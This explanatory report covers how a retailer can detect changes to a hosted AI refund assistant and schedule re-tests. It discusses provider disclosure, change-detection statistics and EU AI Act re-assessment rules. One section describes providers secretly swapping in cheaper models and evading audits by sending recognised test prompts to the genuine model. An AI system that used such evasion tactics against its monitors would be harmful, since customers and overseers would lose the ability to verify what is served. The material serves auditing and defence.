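The UK AI Security Institute's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* describes a numbering system that shows when a change to a test makes old and new results hard to compare. The institute, a government body, raises the number when it changes something that can affect scores, such as a time limit. If only the commands for running the test change, it changes a letter instead. When the number has changed, testers can run the old model on the new test or the new model on the old test. Using the old test still works when the old model is no longer available, but it keeps any mistakes that the new test was meant to correct.

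## Can outsiders tell that a system has changed?

Before the retailer can decide which October records to reuse, it has to know that something has changed. It knows about its own edits to the prompt and the returns policy. For the parts that other companies run, it must either rely on those companies' disclosures or send test requests and look for changes in the answers.

### What providers disclose

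*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reviewed the public documents of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them. It examined whether an outsider could connect a published safety evaluation to the system customers use. The paper calls this connection a chain of custody, the legal term for a record of who has held a piece of evidence.

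To meet the paper's criterion, a provider must name the exact version it evaluated and show through its programming interface (API) which version is answering. It must also explain which changes in behaviour would lead it to run a new evaluation or narrow the claims it bases on the old one. Without that explanation, a customer could know that the version had changed but not whether the provider stood by its earlier results. None of the 13 providers met the full criterion.

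The paper also reports four small probes of live systems. They covered answers that steer a user towards safety without refusing, differences between hosts of the model DeepSeek V3, differences between languages within one deployment, and changes in repeated answers over 30 days. Behaviour varied in all four, but the probes cannot show why. Two hosts of DeepSeek V3 might differ because one compresses the weights, adds a hidden instruction or uses another filter. The language differences aren't evidence of an update, since a model that never changes can still behave differently in French and English.

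Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that offer their own models and found a similar gap.

| What the company does | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers versioned or dated model identifiers | 9 |
| Publishes release notes or a changelog | 8 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Documents a snapshot that customers can choose | 5 |
| Lists the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
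| Flags safety-relevant changes in its notes | 2 |
| Names the evaluated snapshot in its safety report | 1 |
| Lets an outsider confirm that the served version is the evaluated one | 0 |

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while customers use dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report doesn't identify the snapshot behind each result. Only Anthropic names the snapshot it evaluated, but some of its figures for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, some of which had no safeguards. Using the highest score is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those scores don't describe the model on sale.

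One person scored the companies, and a co-author then checked the evidence behind each score without rescoring the companies. Both studies relied largely on public documents, and the companies may keep better records than they publish.

Companies' terms of use may limit outsiders who want to run their own checks. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking or have broader terms about competing products that could cover it. Cohere, which had one of the two highest scores for disclosure, explicitly prohibits benchmarking.

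### Tracking log probabilities

A log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a possible next token (a word or part of a word). A probability of 0.5 has a log probability of about −0.69, and a probability of 0.05 has a log probability of about −3.00. Some providers return log probabilities along with the text.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use log probabilities to detect model changes cheaply. They send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, depending on the provider. They repeat the request many times because the numbers fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model. The mix of customers' requests that a server processes together slightly affects the arithmetic, and different requests may go to different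 chips.

The test compares the average log probability of each token in an old and a new set of replies:

S = (1/n) × Σ |old average − new average|

Here n is the number of different tokens in the replies. Suppose three tokens had averages of −0.50, −1.60 and −3.00 in October, and −0.62, −1.45 and −3.03 in November. The absolute differences are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03, so S is 0.10.

To check whether an S of 0.10 could be due to chance, the tester pools the old and new replies, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates S, then repeats this many times. If only four of 1,000 random splits give a value of 0.10 or more, chance is unlikely to explain the result.

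Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, which they made by fine-tuning the models, removing some of their weights or adding random noise. The table compares log probabilities with two other methods. AUC is the chance that a method scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
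|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of text samples | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges for the top two methods overlap considerably, so the main advantage of log probabilities is their lower price. The log-probability method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning and the removal of about 0.1% of the weights. It was much worse at detecting LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that makes far smaller changes to the weights.

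The $0.14 pays for only one request an hour, so collecting 24 replies takes a day. A fault that lasted an hour, such as the worst of Anthropic's misrouting in August 2025, would affect at most one of them.

The researchers then spent over four months monitoring 189 endpoints, each an address where one provider serves one model. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. The rate ranged from zero at OpenAI to 2.2 a year at Fireworks. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be stable because anyone can download the weights.

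These figures probably leave out many small changes. To avoid false alarms, the researchers counted a change only if S was above 1.0 and far above its recent level. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The 0.10 shift in the example would not have counted, nor would many of the small alterations that the method detected in the laboratory.

The researchers couldn't confirm the changes with the providers either. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply to their questions, while Lambda and Nebius declined to share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

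Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, returned log probabilities. Providers can also make the method more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

### Comparing samples of text

If an endpoint returns only text, a tester can compare two collections of answers to the same prompts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether answers from two sources differ from each other more than answers from the same source do. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token:

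Distance = similarity within old + similarity within new − 2 × similarity between old and new

Suppose two October answers to the same prompt match at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two November answers, but an October answer and a November answer match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the system had stayed the same, answers from different months would also match at about 12 positions, and the distance would be close to zero. The tester can again use random splits to find out how large a distance chance could produce.

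Using ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compression and hidden watermarks, with a false alarm rate of 5%. It detected mild rounding to a 16-bit format much less often. It could also detect fine-tuning on computer code by comparing how models continued Wikipedia articles, which fits the earlier evidence that training for one task affects others.

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one Llama model differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Together AI's endpoints passed every test; the paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

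Hourly monitoring with this method is expensive because each comparison needs so much text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, reduced the cost by choosing prompts for which the model's two favourite next tokens are almost tied. Their method depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses a token:

P(token) = exp(z/T) ÷ sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens

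Suppose a model gives two tokens the same raw score, far above the rest, so that each has a probability of 50%. If an update raises one score by 0.01, that token's probability rises to only 50.25% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.995% at a temperature of 0.001. At the lower temperature, an answer that used to vary becomes almost constant.

To find suitable prompts, the researchers send many very short ones three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce different answers. They collect 50 reference answers to each of five such prompts, then ask for three new answers to each whenever they check for a change. If a prompt's two possible answer tokens are still equally likely, its three new answers will all be the same a quarter of the time. This will happen for all five prompts in the same check only about once in 1,000 checks.

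In the laboratory, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, while the older text comparison cost $67 to reach 0.88. The newer method has trouble with models whose reasoning is hidden, because the tester can't observe the first token the model produces.

The researchers also watched 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion.

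Eight changes in 23 days would be about 2.4 a year for each endpoint, nearly three times the rate in the log probability study. The two studies covered different endpoints and used different thresholds, so neither rate can be reliably applied to the provider behind a particular refund assistant.

### When the provider hides a swap

These methods assume that the provider treats test requests like any others. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a provider secretly substitutes a cheaper model and tries to avoid detection.

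Several checks failed to detect that a model had been compressed. Programs trained to recognise a model by its writing style did no better than guessing at telling the original from a compressed version. Benchmark scores were also very close. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its compressed version 77.8%. Asking the model about itself didn't help, because models could rarely give their own size or say whether they had been compressed, and an added system prompt could make them identify themselves as a different model.

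Cai and colleagues also had much less success with text comparison than Gao and colleagues did. For three smaller models, the test detected compression less than 20% of the time. The gap is hard to explain because compression was one of the changes that Gao and colleagues detected well.

A provider can make detection harder by using the substitute for only some requests. When Cai and colleagues took 20% of answers from a compressed model and the rest from the original, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false alarm rate. Partial substitution can also happen by accident. Anthropic's misrouting peaked at 16% of requests, so a similar text comparison could easily have missed it.

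A determined provider could also recognise test prompts, such as well-known benchmark questions or the single letter "x", and send only those to the genuine model. The retailer can make this harder by testing with its own refund requests, which look like ordinary traffic.

Honest providers can fail these tests too. When Cai and colleagues asked for the most probable answer to 100 prompts, the answers from API services never exactly matched those from the same model running on the researchers' own computers. They attribute this to differences in hardware and software. The retailer can avoid part of the problem by comparing an endpoint's answers with those it gave in October instead of with another host's. This wouldn't reveal a substitution that the provider had made before October, but in that case the October test would already have been run on the substitute.

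Passing a text-comparison test doesn't prove that a service is supplying the model it advertises, because the test covers only the sampled answers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of services that resell access to well-known models, gives this warning about the text comparison it used to support its findings of mismatched models.

### From an alarm to a decision

Detecting a change doesn't show whether it affects refunds. Gao and colleagues compared the distance between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems. Distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. Some alarms may be almost meaningless. One of the 37 suspected changes in the log probability study altered the returned tokens but not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

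Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If the retailer ran a test every hour with a 5% false alarm rate, it would get about 438 false alarms a year. A stricter threshold reduces that number but makes the test miss more real changes.

Some important changes would not trigger the alarm. If the provider added a filter that blocked messages about medical products, the model's reply to "x" would stay the same, but customers returning a faulty thermometer might get no answer. The alarm therefore works best alongside tests that use real refund requests.

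A small set of requests can miss rare changes. If an update caused an AI assistant to pay a fraudster in one of every 1,000 requests, a check of 100 requests would miss the problem about 90% of the time. Larger samples help, but running them every day would be expensive.

The retailer could combine the two kinds of test by sending a few cheap probes every hour and rerunning its saved requests when the probes showed a lasting change. If 45 of the 3,000 outcomes differed from October, employees could read those 45 cases instead of all 3,000. The retailer would need to have run the October test twice to know how many outcomes change by chance. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a fixed set of old cases and fresh cases from changed conditions.

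*ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* argues that the conference should require a similar package from any paper whose main claims depend on a model behind an API. The package would include a few tests of behaviour that ought to stay constant, such as whether the model still returns data in the right format, calls the right tool or refuses the same requests. It would also include a machine-readable record of what the researchers used and a script for rerunning the tests.

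This would help readers who can't reproduce a result work out whether the service has changed since publication. The paper's claims of more stable replications and faster diagnosis are still predictions. Format and tool use are also much easier to keep constant than accuracy. For example, a refund assistant could call the payment tool in the correct format but pay the wrong customer.

### What needs the provider's help

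A provider can supply evidence that outsiders cannot get by sending requests.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifier with each answer | The provider claims that a particular version answered | Proof of the claim; any component that the identifier doesn't cover |
| Change notice | The provider has announced a change, usually with a date | Changes that the provider didn't announce or notice |
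| Cryptographic fingerprint of a file | Two copies of the file are identical | Whether the server used that file; everything outside it |
| Hardware attestation | A protected processor loaded particular software and weights | Components that run elsewhere |

OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes system_fingerprint, an identifier that the API returns with an answer. It represents the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings that OpenAI's servers use to generate text. It changes when OpenAI updates the numerical configuration of its infrastructure, perhaps a few times a year, and also when the customer changes the request settings. The retailer would therefore have to keep its own request settings fixed to learn anything about OpenAI's settings from the identifier. Microsoft's *reproducible output* recommends the same field for monitoring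 changes in Microsoft's systems.

OpenAI warns of a small chance that outputs will differ even when the identifiers and everything else match. The identifier is defined to cover what the servers use to generate text, so it may not cover a separate filter that blocks the text afterwards.

The forum post *the name is not the model* reports that a model behaved differently under the same name depending on the route requests took to reach it. About one refusal in ten on one route, and none on the other, cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that did not appear in the logged system prompt. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of software may have added it, and a customer cannot tell which.

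Change notices can help the retailer interpret an alarm, as Together AI's changelog did. But Abraham and Bucknall found that companies document new models and prices much more thoroughly than changes in how existing models behave. Even a completely open provider can't announce a fault it hasn't found, and Anthropic didn't know about its misrouting when it began.

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file almost certainly changes the hash. The retailer can calculate hashes of its own system prompt, returns policy and tool descriptions on the day of the test and compare them with new ones every morning. A different hash doesn't show how much a file has changed, since correcting a comma and halving the return window would both produce one.

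Hashes of model weights are harder to use because the customer usually doesn't have the file. The host Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall consider this the strongest link between a tested and a served version in their sample, and argue that it lets an evaluator verify that the two are identical. That claim is slightly too strong if Replicate alone calculates the hash and runs the model, because the evaluator still has to trust that Replicate ran the version it named.

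A cryptographic proof that an answer came from a particular model can remove some of the need for that trust. But according to the log probability paper, one such system takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, which is far too slow for a customer waiting for a refund.

Hardware attestation is a faster way to tell whether a system has changed. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that the provider's other software cannot alter. The hardware calculates a hash of what it loads and signs the result with a secret key. A customer can check the signature and compare the hash with the one from the day of the test. If the hash covers both the protected software and the weights, a match would show that neither has changed, even if the provider keeps the weights secret.

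Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed a small Llama model. With 64 simultaneous requests, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens a second, or about 3%. The wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. Adoption is the larger obstacle, because providers need suitable hardware and have to offer the signed reports. Customers also need a way to find out which software and weights a hash represents, and they have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

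Attestation would not cover a router or filter outside the protected area. It also would not cover the courier's parcel-tracking tool unless the courier provided its own attestation.

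## How can a re-test date be calculated?

The petroleum code sets an inspection date by dividing a vessel's spare metal by its corrosion rate and halving the result. The retailer can't use this method because an update can change behaviour suddenly. For example, the refund assistant could fail 1% of requests for ten weeks, then 4% from the day the provider replaces the model. The retailer can still estimate the probability that a damaging change has already happened.

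### Counting changes

Suppose changes to the configuration arrive at random, at an average rate of r a month. Each has a probability p of invalidating the October result, meaning that it pushes the failure rate past a limit the retailer chose beforehand. After t months, the expected number of invalidating changes is r × p × t. If the changes are independent, the chance that none of them has invalidated the result is:

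Chance that the result still holds = exp(−r × p × t)

With two changes a month and a p of 5%, the chance is exp(−0.1 × 12), or about 30%, after a year. It falls below 90% after about one month. These inputs are illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on p:

| Share of changes that invalidate the result (p) | Chance it holds after a year | Time until the chance falls below 90% | Time until it falls below 50% |
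|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 5.3 months | 35 months |
| 5% | 30% | 1.1 months | 6.9 months |
| 20% | 1% | 8 days | 1.7 months |

The retailer can estimate r from its own records and the provider's notices, although it will miss silent changes. Estimating p is much harder, because the retailer would have to run a full test after each of many changes. If 20 changes in a row left the result intact, p could still be as high as 14%. Showing that p is below 5% would take 59 harmless changes, or about two and a half years at two a month, and by then the provider would probably have retired the model. p also varies with the type of change, since correcting a comma in the prompt is much less risky than replacing the model.

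Real changes aren't independent either. Claude Code went through six changes in 47 days, and three of them reversed the other three. A reversal can make an old result valid again, which the formula doesn't allow for. Changes that are harmless alone can do harm together, as OpenAI suspected happened in the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The formula also leaves out changes in what customers ask, so the retailer would have to add a separate rate for those.

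### How many requests a re-test needs

A frequent re-test is practical only if it is small enough to afford. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a standard formula for the number of cases needed to compare two models. For answers that are either right or wrong, it is equivalent to:

Requests needed = 7.85 × (d − g²) ÷ g²

Here g is the gap between the two failure rates, and d is the share of requests on which exactly one version fails. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size g when there is one.

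Suppose the old version fails 1% of requests and the new one 2%, and their failures overlap only by chance. Exactly one version then fails on 2.96% of requests, so the test needs 7.85 × (0.0296 − 0.0001) ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 requests. The retailer would need the same number for each version if it tested them on different requests. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed, so detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2% takes about 43,000 requests per version. The 3,000 requests from October are enough to detect a doubling of the failure rate, but far too few to detect a rise of a fifth.

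Running the same requests on both versions reduces the number if the versions tend to fail on the same ones:

| Failures the two versions share | Requests to detect 1% to 2% | Requests to detect 1% to 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Only those expected by chance | 2,300 | 43,000 |
| A third of the old failures | 1,800 | 30,000 |
| All of the old failures | 780 | 3,900 |

The last row is the best case, in which the new version adds failures and fixes none. The saving is modest in the second row, which matches the earlier example where the versions shared 10 of 30 failures. On 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing reduced the required number by a factor of 1.3 to 5.4, with a median of 2.15.

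The usual test for paired results is McNemar's test, which ignores the requests that both versions got right or both got wrong. If the update didn't change the failure rate, regressions and fixes should be about equally common. Suppose the new version causes 25 regressions and 10 fixes among the 3,000 requests, raising failures from 30 to 45. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance only 1.7% of the time. If the 30 and 45 failures had come from two separate samples, a difference at least that large would happen by chance about 8% of the time, and the retailer might have dismissed it.

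Small paired tests can easily miss a decline. If 1.3% of outcomes change, a test of 400 requests will contain about five changed cases. Even if all five are regressions, McNemar's test gives a 6% probability of a split this uneven by chance, which is above the usual 5% cutoff. *Judging the Judges* (2026) says to treat such a result as "no evidence of effect" at that sample size, which is weaker than evidence of no effect. With so few changed cases, the tester should also calculate the probability exactly instead of using the common approximation. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) switches to the exact version when fewer than 25 pairs differ.

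### When the test finds no failures

Suppose the assistant paid none of the 3,000 refunds twice. The highest failure rate that fits this result, at 95% confidence, is:

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 3,000, the bound is about 0.1%, so a retailer that handles a million requests a year could still pay up to 1,000 refunds twice. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take about 30,000 requests without a double payment.

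Ruling out rare, costly errors by testing the assistant alone is therefore expensive. Abbas and colleagues suggest letting an assistant draft a refund explanation but not issue the refund without a separate check. The retailer can then test the check directly by making the assistant attempt payments that the check should block.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, illustrates this with an invented refund agent whose payments pass through a separate authorisation service. The service must block refunds above a limit, and the testers decide beforehand that the upper bound on its failure rate may be at most 10%. None of 25 forced attempts gets through, but the bound is 13.7%, so the claim remains unresolved. After a repair, none of 60 gets through and the bound falls to 6.0%, low enough for a small pilot. (These bounds come from two-sided intervals, which are slightly stricter than the formula above.)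 A 6% bound would be far too weak for a general release, but forcing attempts is much quicker than waiting for the agent to make the mistake by itself.

### False alarms from repeated tests

With a 5% false alarm rate, even 24 tests a year give the retailer a 71% chance of at least one false alarm when no change does any harm. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) explains that the rate also rises above the advertised level within a single test if someone applies a fixed-size test repeatedly, checking the result after every few requests and stopping as soon as it looks significant.

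A sequential test lets the retailer check after every request. One such test works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that each changed case is a regression. If the gambler stakes 40% of the money each time, a regression multiplies it by 1.4 and a fix multiplies it by 0.6. When regressions are no more common than fixes, the bets don't favour the gambler, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The retailer can raise an alarm at $20 and keep the false alarm rate at 5% or less, no matter how often it checks.

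After nine regressions in a row, the gambler would have $20.66. After the 25 regressions and 10 fixes in the earlier example, the gambler would have 1.4²⁵ × 0.6¹⁰, or about $27. A sequential test can stop early, but it needs stronger evidence than a test of a fixed size. Kotawala found that sequential testing roughly doubled the threshold a difference between two models had to pass.

Zhou and colleagues use bets of this kind to reach one of three verdicts on an update: accuracy improved, worsened or changed by no more than a chosen tolerance. The third verdict is useful to the retailer because it requires evidence that the change is small, not just a failure to find a difference. Their method also uses an automated judge to choose which answers people should check. In simulations and on two collections of questions, the method needed fewer human judgements than the alternatives. Checking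 mostly the answers that the judge assessed with low confidence worked less well, because its high-confidence judgements can also be wrong.

### Checking only the cases that changed

Human judgement is probably the largest cost of a re-test. If an employee takes three minutes to assess each decision, 3,000 decisions take 150 hours, while 50 decisions take two and a half hours. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, saves most of this time by running the old and new versions on the same live requests. Where they reach the same outcome, they are either both right or both wrong, so nobody needs to check which. If they differ on 0.5% of requests, their failure rates cannot differ by more than 0.5 percentage points. A retailer with a tolerance of one percentage point could then approve the update without judging any answers, once it had compared enough requests to be confident in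 the 0.5% figure.

Balachandran tested the method on 785 updates, mostly to simple classifiers. In the main tests, with a tolerance of one point, 56% of the acceptable updates needed no human judgement. Those with more disagreement needed a median of 327 judgements, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every request. The method raised no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities and caught 98.6% of the regressions of two points or more within 5,000 requests. On 70 updates to small language models, it caught about 92%.

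The method would suit the refund assistant's three outcomes of paying, refusing and handing over. It wouldn't cover the wording of the explanation, because Balachandran's guarantee excludes open-ended text that a judge has to rate. In the earlier example, between 1.3% and 1.7% of outcomes changed, which is above the one-point tolerance, so employees would have to judge some of the changed cases. The version being tested would also need a dummy payment tool, or customers could get two refunds.

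The guarantee no longer holds if employees choose cases to check because the outcomes already look bad. If they checked only decisions that customers complained about, for example, they would miss most wrong payments. The guarantee also assumes a stable mix of requests. When Balachandran simulated sudden bursts of different traffic, the method's 95% interval missed the true difference in 15.6% of runs. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 requests reduced the misses to 6.5%.

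A series of approvals needs its own limit on errors. Balachandran divides one error budget among all future updates, so with a total of 5%, the first update gets about 3%, the second 0.8% and the third 0.3%. Balachandran argues that this prevents "bio-creep", a gradual decline through repeated lenient approvals, but it does so only when a single update causes a decline larger than the tolerance. Ten updates could each add 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate and correctly pass a one-point tolerance, yet together raise the rate from 1% to 3%. To catch this, the retailer should compare each new version with the saved October answers as well as with the version it replaces.

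The calculation must also restart when the test changes. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) treats a benchmark with new questions as a new target and gives it a separate share of the error budget. If the retailer added cases for a new kind of fraud, the gambler would start again with $1 and have to reach a target above $20.

### Scoring how quickly evidence decays

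Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, propose a more general way to set the date. They would give each decision about a system, such as keeping it in service, a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score falls as the evidence ages, and the operator certifies the system again when it drops below a threshold. They illustrate the decline with this curve:

Confidence after t months = C × exp(−λ × t)

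If the starting confidence C is 0.95, the threshold is 0.80 and the decay rate λ is 0.1 a month, the next certification is due after ln(0.95 ÷ 0.80) ÷ 0.1, or 1.7 months. Halving λ doubles the interval to 3.4 months.

The curve has the same shape as the step-change model, with λ in place of r × p, but the score measures how well the evidence supports a decision. Srivastava and Sah stress that it isn't a probability about the world. They require it to be calibrated, so that about 95% of decisions with a score of 0.95 turn out to be right. To check that, someone would have to rerun old evaluations on many systems after different intervals and count how many results still held.

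Srivastava and Sah describe the curve as illustrative, accept that real decay often comes in jumps, and report no measured λ for any system. They also acknowledge that nobody has validated the framework against the results of real decisions. Their advice to base the re-test date on a measured decay rate instead of the calendar is sound, but the retailer has no measured rate to use.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) applies the same kind of curve to the certified robustness of AI agents. It claims that the decline is slow at first and then accelerates, so that recent certificates keep most of their weight. But an exponential curve falls fastest at the start. At a decay rate of 0.1 a month, a score of 1 loses 0.095 in the first month and only 0.032 in the twelfth. The paper also proposes random spot checks, which become more likely the longer it has been since the last one. This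 proposal is more useful because it can catch a sudden decline between scheduled tests.

A single score also doesn't show what has gone out of date. Mirto and colleagues point out that changing data, accumulated memory, altered tools and ageing benchmarks affect different parts of a system, yet one λ would combine them all. Reynolds objects to putting different kinds of support on one scale, and *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advises that evidence "should not collapse into a single score". If its score fell to 0.7, the retailer wouldn't know whether to test the payment tool again or collect newer requests.

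Srivastava's *R-BED* avoids this with a register that lists, for each piece of evidence, the configuration tested, an expiry date and the components the evidence depends on. The effect of a change follows from its size and from how much the evidence depends on the changed component:

| Dependence on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Re-test | Invalid |
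| Relevant | No effect | Review | Re-test |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still applies. "Re-test" means the evidence can support the existing service until a deadline but cannot justify giving the assistant more authority. The register would save the retailer from repeating every test after every edit, but only if the dependencies were listed correctly. The rules also don't account for the combined effect of many small patches, and Srivastava advises operators to set their own limit for that. Nobody has yet tested whether the register works in practice.

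### A schedule for the refund assistant

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends matching how often each part of a system is checked to how quickly that part changes. For the refund assistant, this could mean a short test after every change, a full test after a few named changes, monitoring in between, and a deadline for the next full test.

| When | What the retailer does | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
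| All the time | Sends cheap probes and checks a random sample of live decisions | A lasting shift leads to a short test |
| At every known change, including a one-line prompt edit | Runs 400 saved requests and reads every changed outcome | A serious or unexplained regression leads to a full test |
| At a new model, a new tool or power, a new returns policy or a launch in another country | Runs the 3,000 saved requests and new cases for whatever has changed | An employee approves payments until the assistant passes |
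| By the latest date, even if nothing seems to have changed | Runs a full test that includes recent requests | The old result lapses if the test is late |

If an update breaks 1% of requests, a short test of 400 has a 98% chance of including at least one of them, but if it breaks 0.1%, the chance is only 33%. A short test that finds no new failures therefore doesn't by itself show that the October result holds for the new version. The 400 requests also need to represent the other 2,600, especially the disputed refunds, where the assistant fails most often.

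The step-change formula can give a first estimate of the latest date. Suppose the retailer makes or learns of two changes a month, 5% of them would invalidate the result, and the short test catches 80% of those. The test would then miss 2 × 5% × 20%, or 0.02, invalidating changes a month. The 23-day monitoring study by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues suggests about 0.2 silent changes a month. If 5% of those would invalidate the result and the probes missed them all, they would add another 0.01 a month.

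At a combined rate of 0.03 a month, the chance that the result still holds falls to 90% after three and a half months. A test run on 1 October would therefore need repeating in mid-January, or sooner if one of the named changes happened first. The retailer might bring the date forward to the first week of January, when disputed returns start to rise.

The date is only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it. If the short test caught half of the damaging changes instead of 80%, the interval would fall to less than two months. If only 1% of changes were damaging, it would rise to about a year and a half. The retailer should therefore set a maximum, much as the petroleum code caps its interval at ten years when measured corrosion is very slow. Srivastava's default limits range from 90 days for the highest-priority systems to 365 days for the lowest, but these are also illustrative.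 Until the retailer has compared several old results with later full tests, choosing a limit of three or six months will be a matter of judgement, and the retailer should record its reasons next to the date.

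## Which changes do current rules say require a new assessment?

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets no re-test date for a refund assistant, so the retailer can choose its own. The Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, and its list of high-risk uses includes hiring but not handling refunds. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example, so a retailer that used AI to choose its staff would have to know which changes to the system require a new assessment.

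### The EU test for high-risk systems

The company that puts a high-risk system on the market, called its provider, must first carry out a conformity assessment. This establishes whether the system meets requirements on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and several other matters. Article 3(23) defines which later changes count as a substantial modification:

Substantial modification = not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment AND (compliance affected OR intended purpose changed)

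Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with the same user. If a system continues to learn after release, the resulting changes don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, covered them in the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

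The definition is hard to apply because a provider usually has to test a changed system to learn whether the change affected compliance. Read literally, it allows a provider that hasn't run the test to claim that it knows of no substantial modification. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers more broadly to changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. This wording is more practical because a plausible effect would be enough to require an assessment. But a recital can only help interpret the Act's articles, not override them.

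A new assessment doesn't have to repeat every test. According to CERRE, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules requires no new tests or documents for aspects of a product that a change doesn't affect. For example, a provider that retrained its hiring system could probably reuse the old evidence on how the system keeps its logs.

Some systems also need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation officially approved to carry out assessments. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 44*, a certificate lasts at most five years for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, and at most four years for the uses in the Act's own list, which include biometrics and recruitment. The notified body can extend the certificate for further periods of the same length after a re-assessment. If the body finds that the system no longer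 meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline.

Four years is a long time for a system built on a language model. The original GPT-5 snapshot is due to shut down after sixteen months, so a system that relied on models with that lifespan would use three of them before its certificate expired. The four-year limit also doesn't affect most hiring software, because Article 43 lets providers of recruitment systems assess their own compliance without a notified body. These providers have no certificate to renew and must repeat the assessment only after a substantial modification.

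These rules do not affect hiring software yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since July, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for recruitment and the other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The articles on re-assessment and certificates are in a different part of the Act. Artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 44, but an assessor has little to check until the high-risk requirements apply.

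Most systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that released its hiring software in November 2027 could avoid the requirements for years by making no significant design changes. This gives vendors a reason to delay improvements as well as risky changes.

### Three changes to a hiring system

CERRE illustrates the test with a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. In the clearest case, the retailer starts using it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. If the initial assessment anticipated none of these changes to the system's purpose, data and abilities, they are very likely to be a substantial modification.

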